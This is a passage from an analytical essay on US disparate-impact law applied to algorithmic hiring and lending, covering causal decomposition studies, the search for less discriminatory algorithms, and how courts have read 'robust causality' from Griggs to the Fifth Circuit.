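Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, tries a similar separation on real credit decisions, which fall under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The data are 89,465 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 9.5% of white applicants and 17.0% of black applicants. After adjusting for the income and racial makeup of each applicant's neighbourhood, Rajamanickam estimates that race raised the denial rate by 7.9 percentage points.

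| Route from race to denial | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 |
| Debt relative to income | 2.4 |
| Credit score | 1.6 |
| Income | 1.4 |
| Loan relative to property value | 0.7 |

The direct effect is the gap that would remain if black and white applicants all had finances typical of white applicants from similar neighbourhoods. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 3.6 points. Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the other 6.1 points with disparate impact, which a lender may be able to justify. On this account, a lender that stopped treating black applicants differently would still have about three-quarters of its gap.

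The study's proof does not support its claim that the method works even if something unrecorded affects both people's finances and their chances of denial. The proof assumes that the denial rate among people who actually have a certain level of debt equals the rate that would result from giving people that level of debt. If insecure work leads people to borrow more and also worries lenders, the two rates would differ, and the analysis would attribute some of the effect of insecure work to debt. The 1.9 points are therefore not the reliable minimum for direct discrimination that the study claims. They may also include the effects of legitimate factors missing from the records, such as savings.

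Another problem is that the public records don't contain credit scores. Rajamanickam infers the score from the interest rate for approved loans, and from the lender's stated reason for denial for denied loans. The study's explanation of each decision therefore rests partly on information from the decision itself. If a lender exaggerated black applicants' credit problems when it turned them down, its denials would appear better justified.

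The two studies also classify similar information in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues treat an applicant's state as a forbidden proxy, while Rajamanickam treats the neighbourhood as background and adjusts for it before measuring the gap. If lenders denied more people in mostly black neighbourhoods whatever their race, the practice originally called "redlining", that adjustment would remove much of the effect from the 7.9 points. Rajamanickam acknowledges that the neighbourhood could instead count as a mediator, which would move part of the direct effect into the indirect one.

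The mortgage records don't show which lenders used a learned model. They also combine many lenders' decisions, so the estimates describe a statewide pattern and don't isolate any single practice that a plaintiff could challenge.

### Signals that carry both skill and group

Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. A tool could fit that description and still pick up race and age. Mobley's résumé lists a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. The degree is a qualification that also reveals his sex, probably his race and roughly his age, and removing that information would remove part of the qualification.

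Years of experience also mix job-related and proxy signals. People who have done a job for longer are often better at it, which is why Yu and colleagues count experience as business necessity. But women are more likely than men to have taken time out to raise children, and someone treated for cancer may have a gap of a year. A model that reads employment dates can both reward experience and penalise such gaps, and an auditor who has listed "experience" as permitted would pass both effects.

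A variation on the hiring example shows how much the sorting matters. Suppose that instead of postcode, the model uses which of two colleges issued each certificate. Of the 600 certificate holders in group A, 400 trained at North College and 200 at South College. Of the 400 in group B, 100 trained at North and 300 at South. The model gives North graduates a score of 0.70, South graduates 0.50 and everyone else 0.20. It still shortlists 800 people, with rates of 46% for A and 34% for B.

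An auditor who counts the college as part of education would permit the whole 12-point gap, while one who counts it as a proxy would give every certificate holder the average score of 0.60, leaving a gap of 8 points. Suppose North does teach better, but only half of the model's preference for it is justified. The true chances of success are 65% for North's graduates, 55% for South's and 20% for everyone else, and the real gap is 10 points. Both auditors are wrong because the college's name is only partly a sign of skill. To find the real gap, the employer needs a fair measure of how each college's graduates perform, which classifying the college field as permitted or forbidden doesn't provide.

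In free text, it is difficult even to classify signals as job-related or proxies, because the text isn't divided into separate fields. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral towards the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that it hadn't learned other ways to tell women from men.

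Some researchers try to remove group information from inside the model instead. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues describe the smallest change to a model's internal representations that stops any linear classifier from detecting a chosen trait. Their method makes the average representation the same for both groups. If the employer in the original example applied it to the certificate and the postcode, any score that added up the altered values would have the same average in A and B. That would remove both the 8 points that come through the postcode and the 8 that come through the certificate. To keep the certificate's share, the employer would have to decide what is job related and then set the method to protect that information.

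Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division of résumé features is one plausible choice among others. Even so, they call the effect of names and addresses "legally impermissible" under Title VII, which overstates the law. The statute doesn't list forbidden features, and an employer may try to justify any neutral one. The researchers' method also counts any effect that a person's state has on the score through their education as a proxy effect, though a court might well allow that effect. An audit like this would help a court by measuring how much of a disparity depends on each classification, but it can't show that the classification is correct.

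### Whether the employer has to explain the correlation

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich think that an employer whose model has a disparate impact should have to show why the model is job-related. Their essay *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017) is written as the judgment of an imaginary court. The employer's model in the case predicts job performance, but nobody can say why it works. The court holds that once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, a correlation with job performance is not enough, and the employer must explain why the things its model measures matter for the job.

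Their main reason is that an unexplained correlation may itself be a product of discrimination, as when supervisors give their neighbours better ratings. If nobody can rule that out, the employer hasn't shown that the postcode is job related. The employer also chose the model and can examine it, so it can investigate more easily than a rejected applicant can. This fits the burden of persuasion that Title VII already places on the employer.

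One could reply that validation has never required an explanation, and that a stricter rule for models would be hard to justify if they predict as well as conventional tests. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raise a different problem. They argue that people tend to judge an explanation by whether it matches their intuitions, so they may reject a real relationship because it is unfamiliar or accept a false one because it makes a good story. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how and why they built a model as they did, so that others can question those choices.

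The risk from plausible explanations is serious because almost any feature has one. An employer might say, for example, that a postcode predicts success because people who live there have a short commute. If a court accepted that without evidence, the explanation requirement would protect the proxy. The requirement is more useful if the employer has to test its explanation. If commuting is the reason, people from the postcode should be more punctual, and the postcode should stop predicting success once the employer compares people with equally long journeys. If it still predicts success among those people, commuting is at best part of the explanation.

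Some valid predictors would fail even a modest version of this test because nobody could explain well enough why they work. Losing them would hurt employers, and no court appears to have adopted the test. The case for it is strongest where the only measure of success is a supervisor's opinion. Where an employer can measure the work itself fairly, requiring an explanation would mostly exclude features that help identify good workers.

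## Less discriminatory alternatives

An employer can break the law by using the certificate even after validating it, explaining why it predicts success and showing that it lies on a permitted pathway. At the third step, the plaintiff can still win by offering an equally useful alternative with a smaller gap between groups.

Suppose the employer requires the certificate and selects 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, of whom 55% succeed in the job. A plaintiff proposes replacing the certificate with a work-sample test, in which applicants do an hour of the actual work. On this test, 55% of group A and 45% of group B pass, and 55% of those who pass succeed in the job.

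| Requirement | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Succeed in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 550 of 1,000 |
| Work sample | 550 | 450 | 0.82 | 550 of 1,000 |

The gap falls from 20 points to 10, and the employer gets just as many good workers. This can happen because some people without a certificate can do the work and some people with one can't.

No causal estimate for the certificate would have shown this. With this requirement, the effect of group through the certificate is 20 points on selection and 6 points on real success. Both figures come from records of group, certificates and outcomes, so they would be the same if nobody had thought of the work sample. A path-specific effect compares a practice's results with what they would be if people belonged to the other group, whereas the third step compares them with the results of a different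 practice. An expert could therefore draw the causal diagram correctly and still not know whether the employer needs the certificate.

The search for an alternative can be written as an optimisation problem, with h₀ as the employer's current practice:

minimise |rate for A − rate for B| over available practices h, subject to loss(h) ≤ loss(h₀) + δ

This reverses the usual fairness constraint. δ is the amount of performance the employer has to give up. If δ is zero, the alternative must perform at least as well as the current practice. Title VII doesn't give a value for δ or define which practices count as available.

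### Why equally accurate models differ

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a learned model almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap between groups, because accuracy counts mistakes regardless of who they affect. The certificate and the work sample each get 700 of the 2,000 applicants wrong (450 selected people who fail and 250 rejected people who would have succeeded), but the mistakes fall on different people, so the groups' selection rates differ between the two methods. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of different but equally accurate models. It gives a developer less room to reduce the gap as accuracy rises, because there are fewer mistakes to redistribute.

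Training produces some of this variation by accident, since developers usually train on a random part of the data in a random order. Developers also create variation when they choose the features, the type of model and the outcome it predicts. Black and colleagues mention models for choosing which tax returns to audit, where researchers reduced the disparity without collecting new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated. Developers already compare many candidates to find the most accurate one, so also recording each candidate's group gap would take little extra work.

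Black and colleagues conclude that a model is hardly "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. They would require employers to prove, at the second step, that they searched. Soon after *Griggs*, the Fourth Circuit similarly held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971) that a practice is necessary only if no acceptable alternative would work equally well with less racial impact, and several other circuits followed. In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court said it was for the plaintiff to show an alternative, but it said so only in passing and did not reject *Lorillard*. The Uniform Guidelines also make a reasonable search for alternatives part of a validity study.

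The 1991 Act is an obstacle to requiring employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives, because it has the plaintiff demonstrate the alternative. Black and colleagues answer that plaintiffs could still use the third step for alternatives that a reasonable search had missed. That reading is coherent, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) the Eighth Circuit treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. Still, a court would have to accept that Congress wanted employers to prove they had searched, even though it never mentioned a search. The practical case for the duty is stronger than the textual one, because the employer or its supplier has the data and training code, which a rejected applicant lacks. Black and colleagues hoped the EEOC would put the duty into guidance, but the agency has since retreated from disparate impact.

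### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) is more cautious than Black's paper, which Barocas also co-wrote. It begins with a problem for courts. If no two applicants have identical records, someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of past data and has no group gap on another. The rule stores the right answers for the first set and selects everyone in the second. It would outperform any real model on these two sets but be useless for new applicants.

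Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data they held back during training. In a lawsuit, both sides may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably project to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to be suspicious of a plaintiff's complicated neural network that outperforms an employer's simple formula on old records. The comparison is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even when both sides agree on every number.

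They also ask when a gap is mathematically unavoidable. They measure a rule's usefulness as the share of suitable applicants it selects minus λ times the share of unsuitable applicants it selects, where λ is the relative cost of a bad choice. An alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current rule's usefulness is no more than

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋] × (success rate in group 1 − success rate in group 2)

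Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, where group 1 has the higher success rate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants. In the hiring example, 430 people from A and 370 from B would succeed. An employer with perfect foresight would select those 800 and have a 6-point gap. If λ is 1, the way to close the gap with the least loss of usefulness is to add 60 unsuitable people from B, who are 5% of the 1,200 unsuitable applicants, so U* is 0.95. The certificate's usefulness is only 550/800 − 450/1,200 = 0.31. An employer therefore can't argue that different success rates alone make its gap inevitable.

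The calculation assumes that someone knows in advance who will succeed, so it shows that a better rule exists but not that anyone could find it. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better rule exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case efficiently. They also give an efficient way to get as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap, provided the developer knows every applicant's true chance of success. If the law ignores trivial improvements, the hardness result is therefore not much of a defence. Not knowing applicants' true chances is a more serious obstacle to finding a better rule.

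Their experiments tested an ordinary search without it. They used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a smaller German credit dataset. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions on random samples of the training data. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen version with the average of the 100 on the Adult data.

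| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | −1.0 point | +0.012 |

A simple search reduces the gap, sometimes with no loss of performance, but not by much. On the German data, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference. The claim that a less discriminatory alternative "almost always exists" therefore doesn't mean that the alternative will reduce the gap much.

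The chosen model was often not the best of its 100 on new data. Even on the Adult data, this search found the best one in only 37% to 73% of runs, depending on the type of model. So an honest developer will sometimes reject a model that turns out to have a smaller gap. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence against an employer, but Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for such rejections. A court could reasonably ask what the employer's own tests showed when it made the choice.

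Employers also complain that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The developer decides how large an improvement would justify the cost of training one more model, and stops when the expected improvement is provably smaller. They bound that improvement by multiplying two quantities, the most a better model could gain and the chance that the next model is better. After t models, with confidence 1 − α, that chance is at most

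1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After training 100 models, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one having a smaller gap is at most 7.4%. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, one more model would reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average, even if any better model had no gap at all. In tests on credit, employment and mortgage data, the gains were much smaller. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

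An employer could show a court this kind of certificate, but it covers only repetitions of the same training procedure. Retraining a model on data about certificates and postcodes would never have produced the work-sample test. Hays and colleagues accept that their rule is part of a larger search, and suggest that a firm that has exhausted retraining should spend its effort elsewhere. In many cases the better alternative will probably come from measuring something new.

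### What a claimant can prove

A plaintiff usually can't retrain the employer's model. Cen and colleagues propose a way for her to show that a better model exists without building one. Among models of a given size, the best achievable combinations of loss and group gap form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Along this curve, the gap can shrink only if loss rises. If the employer's model has a much larger gap than the point on the curve with the same loss, less discriminatory alternatives exist.

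Tracing the curve normally means training many models as large as the employer's. With this method, a claimant can trace it without the employer's model, using test data, a small sample of the training data, the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

1. She trains small models on the sample, penalising each for its group gap by a different amount, and plots their losses and gaps.
2. She fits a formula to the lowest points: lowest loss at gap Δ = a + b/N^α + b/D^β + g(Δ). N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of training examples. The curve g has three constants of its own, which makes seven in all.
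3. She puts in the employer's N and D and compares the result with the employer's model.

According to the formula, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so a developer can estimate the shape using models that take less compute to train. Cen and colleagues derived this under fairly strong assumptions, including that group membership is unrelated to the other inputs. They then tested it on 10,000 simulated people with 20 features each, deliberately breaking that assumption. For each model size, they tried 100 penalties, three times each. The formula fitted the results well, though imperfectly.

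This is promising but still well short of courtroom evidence. The experiments used no real applicants, and they varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, so they didn't test the part of the formula that depends on the amount of data. Several sets of constants fitted the same points, which could matter a great deal when a claimant extrapolates to a much larger model. Fitting seven constants to seven small models, which Cen and colleagues say is enough, would leave no data for checking the fit.

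They also call the method conservative, because the models a claimant trains are never quite the best possible. Yet they suggest that she may want to choose a fitted curve that lies entirely below her results. A lower curve makes the employer's model look worse, which an opposing expert would surely point out.

The curve also raises a legal difficulty. Courts want evidence that a proposed alternative would reduce the disparity, and an employer can hardly refuse to adopt an alternative that exists only as a point on a curve. Cen and colleagues recognise that judges may not accept the curve as proof, and suggest that a claimant could use it to support a request for access to the model and its data, which seems its most realistic use.

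### What it costs to close a pathway

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) conclude in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension", which appears to conflict with Black and colleagues. The two claims can both be true. Plečko and Bareinboim start with the most accurate model possible, so any further condition can only reduce its accuracy, whereas Black and colleagues start with whatever model a company uses, which is seldom the best available.

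Plečko and Bareinboim measure the cost of fairness separately for each causal pathway, as a path-specific excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the best model with the pathway closed − loss of the best model with it open

Group has no effect through a closed pathway, and the equal-effect requirement applies to the pathways left open. In the hiring example, the best model with the certificate pathway open is 0.25 + 0.30 × T, and its average squared error is 0.2175. With the pathway closed, a model that doesn't receive the applicant's group has to give everyone 0.40. This removes a 6-point gap in scores but raises the error to 0.24, an excess loss of 0.0225. The causal fairness/utility ratio is the reduction in the gap divided by the excess loss. An employer can use it to see which pathway's closure reduces the gap most relative to the accuracy lost.

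One of their examples uses the Broward County records on reoffending. They measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. The accuracy lost by closing one pathway depends on which others are already closed, so they average over all six possible orders. Closing the indirect pathway, through criminal history and the current charge, lowers AUROC by about 12% and reduces the racial gap by 5%. Closing the spurious pathway, through age and gender, lowers AUROC by 6% and reduces the gap by 3%. Closing the direct pathway has little effect. Closing the spurious pathway reduces the gap more for each point of accuracy lost, so the example's imaginary investigators recommend closing it along with the direct one and leaving criminal history in the model.

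The hypothetical court in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* made the opposite choice with the same records. The losses in predictive performance don't determine which choice is right. In another example from the paper, a bank finds that closing its indirect pathway would lower AUROC by 5%, and keeps the pathway because an adviser considers customers' financial behaviour a legitimate reason, a judgement the adviser could have made whatever the size of the loss.

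Excess loss can also make a feature look more necessary than it is, because it measures the loss from removing a feature without replacing it, while the plaintiff at the third step is offering a replacement. If the employer dropped the certificate and selected 1,000 people at random, 400 would succeed instead of 550. An employer's expert could present that difference of 150 as proof of necessity. But the employer could replace the certificate with the work sample and lose none of those 150 successful workers.

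### How good an alternative has to be

Suppose instead that the work sample is slightly worse than the certificate. It costs $100 per applicant, or $200,000 in total, and 540 of the people it selects succeed, compared with 550 for the certificate. Whether it still counts as an alternative depends on the phrase "equally effective", which isn't in Title VII.

The phrase comes from *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), where Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost is relevant. Only a minority of the Court joined that part of her opinion. A majority adopted her formula a year later in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then told courts to apply the law as it stood the day before that decision. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative needn't perform identically and that some added cost is acceptable. This probably reads too much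 into the date, because the question was still unsettled the day before *Wards Cove*.

Courts and agencies have since set different standards for how effective an alternative must be and how much it may cost. Some courts require an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC's 2023 document on AI suggested "comparably effective". The Fourth Circuit said in *Lorillard* that avoiding some extra administrative cost does not excuse discrimination, but in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) the First Circuit rejected costly alternatives that might not have reduced the disparity. Hays and colleagues recount that housing regulators stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, but said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule out an alternative.

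The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest position. Under its 2026 opinion, the alternative must serve the employer "just as well", including on cost, and the plaintiff loses if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". The Office reasons that an employer who rejects an alternative with no drawbacks probably wanted the disparity, while one who rejects a more expensive or less effective alternative probably had an ordinary business reason. This argument is much weaker on the established reading, under which intent doesn't matter.

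The statute gives them little support. When they quote the third step, they add "an equally effective" in square brackets, and they rely on *Wards Cove* for the phrase even though Congress set the statute's cutoff date to exclude that case. The "reasonably debatable" test is even harsher, because in an ordinary civil case a plaintiff wins a debatable point if her evidence is somewhat stronger than the defendant's.

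| Reading | Does the weaker work sample count? |
|---|---|
| Office of Legal Counsel | No, because of either the cost or the 10 lost workers |
| *Watson* and *Wards Cove* | Probably not |
| *Lorillard* | The cost alone is no excuse, but the 10 workers might be |
| EEOC in 2023 | Probably |

It would be hard to show that even the original work sample, which matched the certificate exactly, meets the government's test. If the employer tried both methods and the people hired by each succeeded at the same rate, the employer would need nearly 5,000 hires per method to rule out, with 95% confidence, a true difference of more than two percentage points. Few employers could run such a trial, so the effectiveness of almost any new alternative would remain debatable.

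A dispute over Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, shows the opposite way of treating uncertainty. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that it approved significantly fewer black applicants than white ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and settings. It counted an alternative as good enough if its performance fell within the margin of statistical uncertainty around the original model's. Several alternatives with smaller racial gaps qualified. Upstart replied that the approach would reduce accuracy by an unacceptable amount, and the two sides never agreed, according to Black and colleagues.

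The monitor's argument was sensible because Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty about its own model. But the margin widens when a company has less data. If the employer in the example had records on only 200 certificate holders, the margin would run from about 48% to 62%. A test whose selected applicants succeeded only 49% of the time would then count as equivalent, although the employer would get 60 fewer good workers in every 1,000 it selected. Poor data therefore favor the plaintiff under the monitor's rule and the employer under the Justice Department's. Since the employer usually decides what records to keep, the Justice Department's rule gives it a reason to keep fewer.

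## Two meanings of "cause"

A plaintiff begins a disparate-impact claim by proving that an employer's practice "causes" a disparity. Researchers who calculate path-specific effects study a different cause, the applicant's race or sex. A reader could mistake their figures for the evidence the plaintiff needs because both concern causation.

effect of the practice = gap between A and B with the practice − gap between A and B without it

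effect of group = rate if everyone were in A − rate if everyone were in B

The first calculation changes what the employer does and keeps the applicants as they are, while the second changes the applicants and keeps the employer's model. In the original hiring example, both put the certificate's contribution to the gap at 8 points. The gap would fall from 16 points to 8 if the employer gave everyone the average credit for a certificate, and the effect of group through the certificate is also 8 points. The two figures can differ when something other than group also affects who holds a certificate.

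In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim switch from one question to the other without saying so. They cite a Supreme Court decision for the rule that a plaintiff must show a causal connection between the practice and the disparity, and they give this as a reason to analyse discrimination with causal models. But they then define effects of the protected trait rather than of the practice. These are closer to disparate treatment, where a court asks whether the employer would have treated the same person differently if she had belonged to another group.

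### Specific and robust causation

The rule that a plaintiff must trace a disparity to a particular practice comes from *Wards Cove*. The workers who sued had compared the share of nonwhite workers in unskilled cannery jobs with the share in better-paid jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this comparison was no evidence of how the companies filled the better-paid jobs. The companies hired many cannery workers through a mostly nonwhite union. If they had stopped using the union, the imbalance might have vanished without any change in how they filled the better-paid jobs.

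The workers therefore had to show that each practice they challenged, such as nepotism or a preference for rehiring former employees, had a significantly disparate impact of its own. Otherwise, the Court said, employers could be liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" of imbalances in their workforces. Congress kept this rule in 1991 but added the exception for elements that nobody can separate.

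The Court also wanted plaintiffs to compare the people selected with the qualified applicants. That makes sense only if "qualified" is defined without the requirement in dispute. Otherwise, Duke Power could have compared only black and white high school graduates, and its diploma requirement would have shown no disparate impact.

The phrase "robust causality" came later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), which Plečko and Bareinboim cite. Texas distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A nonprofit complained that the state gave too many credits to projects in mostly black parts of Dallas and too few to projects in white suburbs. Between 1999 and 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas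 at least 90% white.

The Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing by five votes to four, but told lower courts to examine causation carefully. A claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff can't point to a defendant's policy that causes the disparity. Federal law favours putting these projects in low-income areas. If that law left Texas little choice, the Court said, the state's policy was not the cause and the lower court should dismiss the case. The Court added that a developer's single decision about where to build may not be a policy.

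In both cases the Court asked what the defendant's own conduct had contributed. The other possible causes were a union's membership in one case and a federal statute in the other. Neither question required imagining a person with a different race.

However, the Court also said that robust causality protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". These disparities could be gaps in outcomes, such as who gets a job, or earlier differences between the groups, such as who has a diploma. An employer who requires a diploma creates the gap in hiring but usually not the gap in diplomas.

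### The origin of the gap in Griggs

*Griggs* is strong evidence for the first reading. The Supreme Court wrote that the gap in diplomas and test scores appeared to be "directly traceable to race", because black people in North Carolina had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. Duke Power lost even though it didn't run those schools.

The Court supported this passage with *Gaston County v. United States*, a 1969 case in which the origin of a gap had been decisive. There the Court had barred a North Carolina literacy test for voters because unequal schooling would have made the test an indirect racial restriction on voting. It could have applied the same reasoning to Duke Power and struck down any requirement that passed on the effects of segregated schools. Instead, it said Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and it rejected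 the requirements because the company hadn't shown that they related to the work. An employer with good evidence that its diploma requirement related to the work could presumably have kept it, even though the same schools had produced the same gap.

Courts also decided two other cases by whether the requirement mattered for the job, not by who caused the earlier difference between groups. Women are shorter and lighter than men on average for reasons nobody would call discrimination, yet Alabama lost in *Dothard* because it had not connected height and weight with the work of a prison guard. In *Spurlock*, unequal schooling presumably contributed to the racial gap in college degrees, but United Airlines won because the court accepted that the degree mattered for its flight officers.

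The schools' history probably affected how the justices understood the statute, which may be why the Court mentioned it. They wrote that employers can't keep neutral practices that "freeze" the effects of earlier employment discrimination, and Duke Power had a history of such discrimination. But the test they applied was whether the requirement related to the job.

### The Fifth Circuit's test

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has adopted something close to the second reading in housing cases. In *The Inclusive Communities Project, Incorporated v. Lincoln Property Company* (2019), the court considered a company that refused tenants with federal housing vouchers at about 43 apartment complexes in mostly white areas around Dallas. The plaintiff alleged that 81% of the area's voucher households were black and 10% were white. According to Justia's *Inclusive Communities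 Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the court held that the complaint did not allege the robust causation a claim needs.

Loyola University New Orleans' *Discriminatory Effect*, a guide for lawyers, says the Fifth Circuit now requires a plaintiff to show either that a change in how the defendant enforces a policy caused the disparate impact, or that the policy caused the minority group to be the "dominant group" among those it affects. A landlord's refusal to take vouchers, for example, doesn't meet the second test, because it doesn't cause voucher holders to be black.

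A trial judge applied this reasoning to a community association's policy on voucher tenants. The judge found, in a passage that FindLaw reproduces, that the racial disparities "preexisted" the policy, so the policy could not have caused them. The Fifth Circuit (2020) affirmed the dismissal in an unpublished opinion, which ordinarily isn't precedent.

Duke Power would have won under this test. The racial difference in graduation rates existed before its diploma rule, so the rule did not cause it. The test would help an employer with a predictive model even more, because a model that doesn't receive the applicant's group can only pass on differences that its inputs already contain. If earlier differences didn't count, plaintiffs could hardly ever bring a disparate-impact claim over such a model.

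The result in *Lincoln Property* has some merit. Federal and Texas law let landlords decide whether to take vouchers, and if the 81% figure were enough to require a justification, every Dallas landlord who declined them would have to give one. The figure also describes the racial makeup of the people the policy excludes, not the share of each racial group that it excludes. But a court could address the first problem when considering the landlord's justification, and the second by asking for better statistics. It could do both without requiring the landlord to have caused the racial makeup of the voucher programme.

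Judge Eugene Davis wrote in dissent that the majority's requirements were "simply not found in any controlling precedent", according to the advocacy group People For the American Way. Joseph Singer of Harvard Law School calls the court's approach highly restrictive. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the robust-causality requirement has led courts to an analysis "devoid of history". This is only partly true of the Fifth Circuit, whose test considers history, but only as a defence, because a disparity that is old enough protects the defendant.

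The Fourth Circuit read the same Supreme Court decision differently. A mobile home park in Virginia required every adult tenant to prove legal immigration status before renewing a lease. Undocumented immigrants made up 36.4% of the state's Latino population and 3.6% of everyone else, according to Quimbee's *De Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park L.P*, so the policy threatened Latinos about ten times as often. Although the park hadn't caused that difference, the Fourth Circuit held that the tenants had satisfied the first step and that the trial judge had seriously misconstrued the robust causality requirement, according to Justia's *Giron de Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park LP* (2018). One of the three judges dissented on this point, Courthouse News reported.

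The later history of the case shows why a plaintiff's success at the first step doesn't decide the case. The trial judge next ruled for the park on the ground that it needed the policy to avoid prosecution for harbouring undocumented immigrants. Justia's *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park Limited Partnership* (2024) reports that the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling too. By then the dispute was about whether the park could justify its policy, which would be the question under *Griggs*.

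These are housing cases, but the Office of Legal Counsel wants the same requirement in employment. It writes that the practice itself must cause the impact, "not external factors or other employer practices". If "external factors" means other influences on who gets hired, this adds little to *Wards Cove*. If it means unequal schools, it contradicts *Griggs*. The Office doesn't say which it means. But it criticises an EEOC regulation on affirmative action for telling employers to consider the effects of discrimination by "other persons or institutions", which it says ignores robust causality. That suggests the broader meaning, which includes unequal schools. The statute gives little support for this reading, since it requires the employer's practice to cause the impact and doesn't mention what caused the applicants to differ.

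### Spurious effects in the hiring example

The difference between the two kinds of cause can be measured if a background factor explains half of the certificate gap. In the earlier example, 75% of A's applicants and 25% of B's grew up in the region with many training centres. In this version, group membership affects certificates too. Among applicants from that region, 65% of A and 55% of B hold the certificate. Among the rest, 45% of A and 35% of B do. Overall, 60% of A and 40% of B hold it, as in the original example. Group membership did not cause anyone to grow up in either region, and region has no effect on postcode once group is known.

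Half of all applicants come from each region. If everyone were in A, 55% would hold the certificate, and if everyone were in B, 45% would. The effect of group through the certificate is therefore

(0.55 − 0.45) × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 points

The selection rates haven't changed, and neither has the employer's model.

| Quantity | Original example | With region |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in shortlisting rates | 16 points | 16 points |
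| Fall in the gap if everyone gets the average certificate credit | 8 | 8 |
| Effect of group through the certificate | 8 | 4 |
| Effect of group through the postcode | 8 | 8 |
| Spurious effect, through region | 0 | 4 |

A court would see the first two rows, which an expert can calculate without data on region by running the model on the same applicants with and without credit for the certificate. The last three rows depend on region, and an expert who lacked that data would estimate the effect through the certificate at 8 points instead of 4.

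Causal researchers often treat the spurious part of a gap as different in kind from the rest. Traag and Waltman write that a group difference that is not a causal effect of group is neither a bias nor a disparity. By their definition, the 4 points that come through region are not a disparity. A court that compared selection rates would include them, and the employer would have to justify the certificate for all 8 points.

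A lawyer could argue for the researchers' view from the statute's full text, which refers to a practice that causes a disparate impact "on the basis of race" or another listed trait. The Office of Legal Counsel, discussing the words "because of", cites a 2007 Supreme Court decision for the idea that "based on" indicates a cause without which the result would not have happened. If "on the basis of race" is read the same way, the 4 points wouldn't count, because the applicants' group didn't cause them. But the subject of "causes" in the statute is the practice, and "on the basis of race" can simply identify the groups a court should compare. The four-fifths rule compares groups this way, and so did the evidence in *Griggs*, which didn't adjust for background factors.

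The Virginia park's policy is probably a real example. Whether someone's family recently came from abroad affects both the chance that they are Latino and their immigration status. A causal researcher could reasonably call much of the difference between 36.4% and 3.6% spurious, but the tenants still satisfied the first step.

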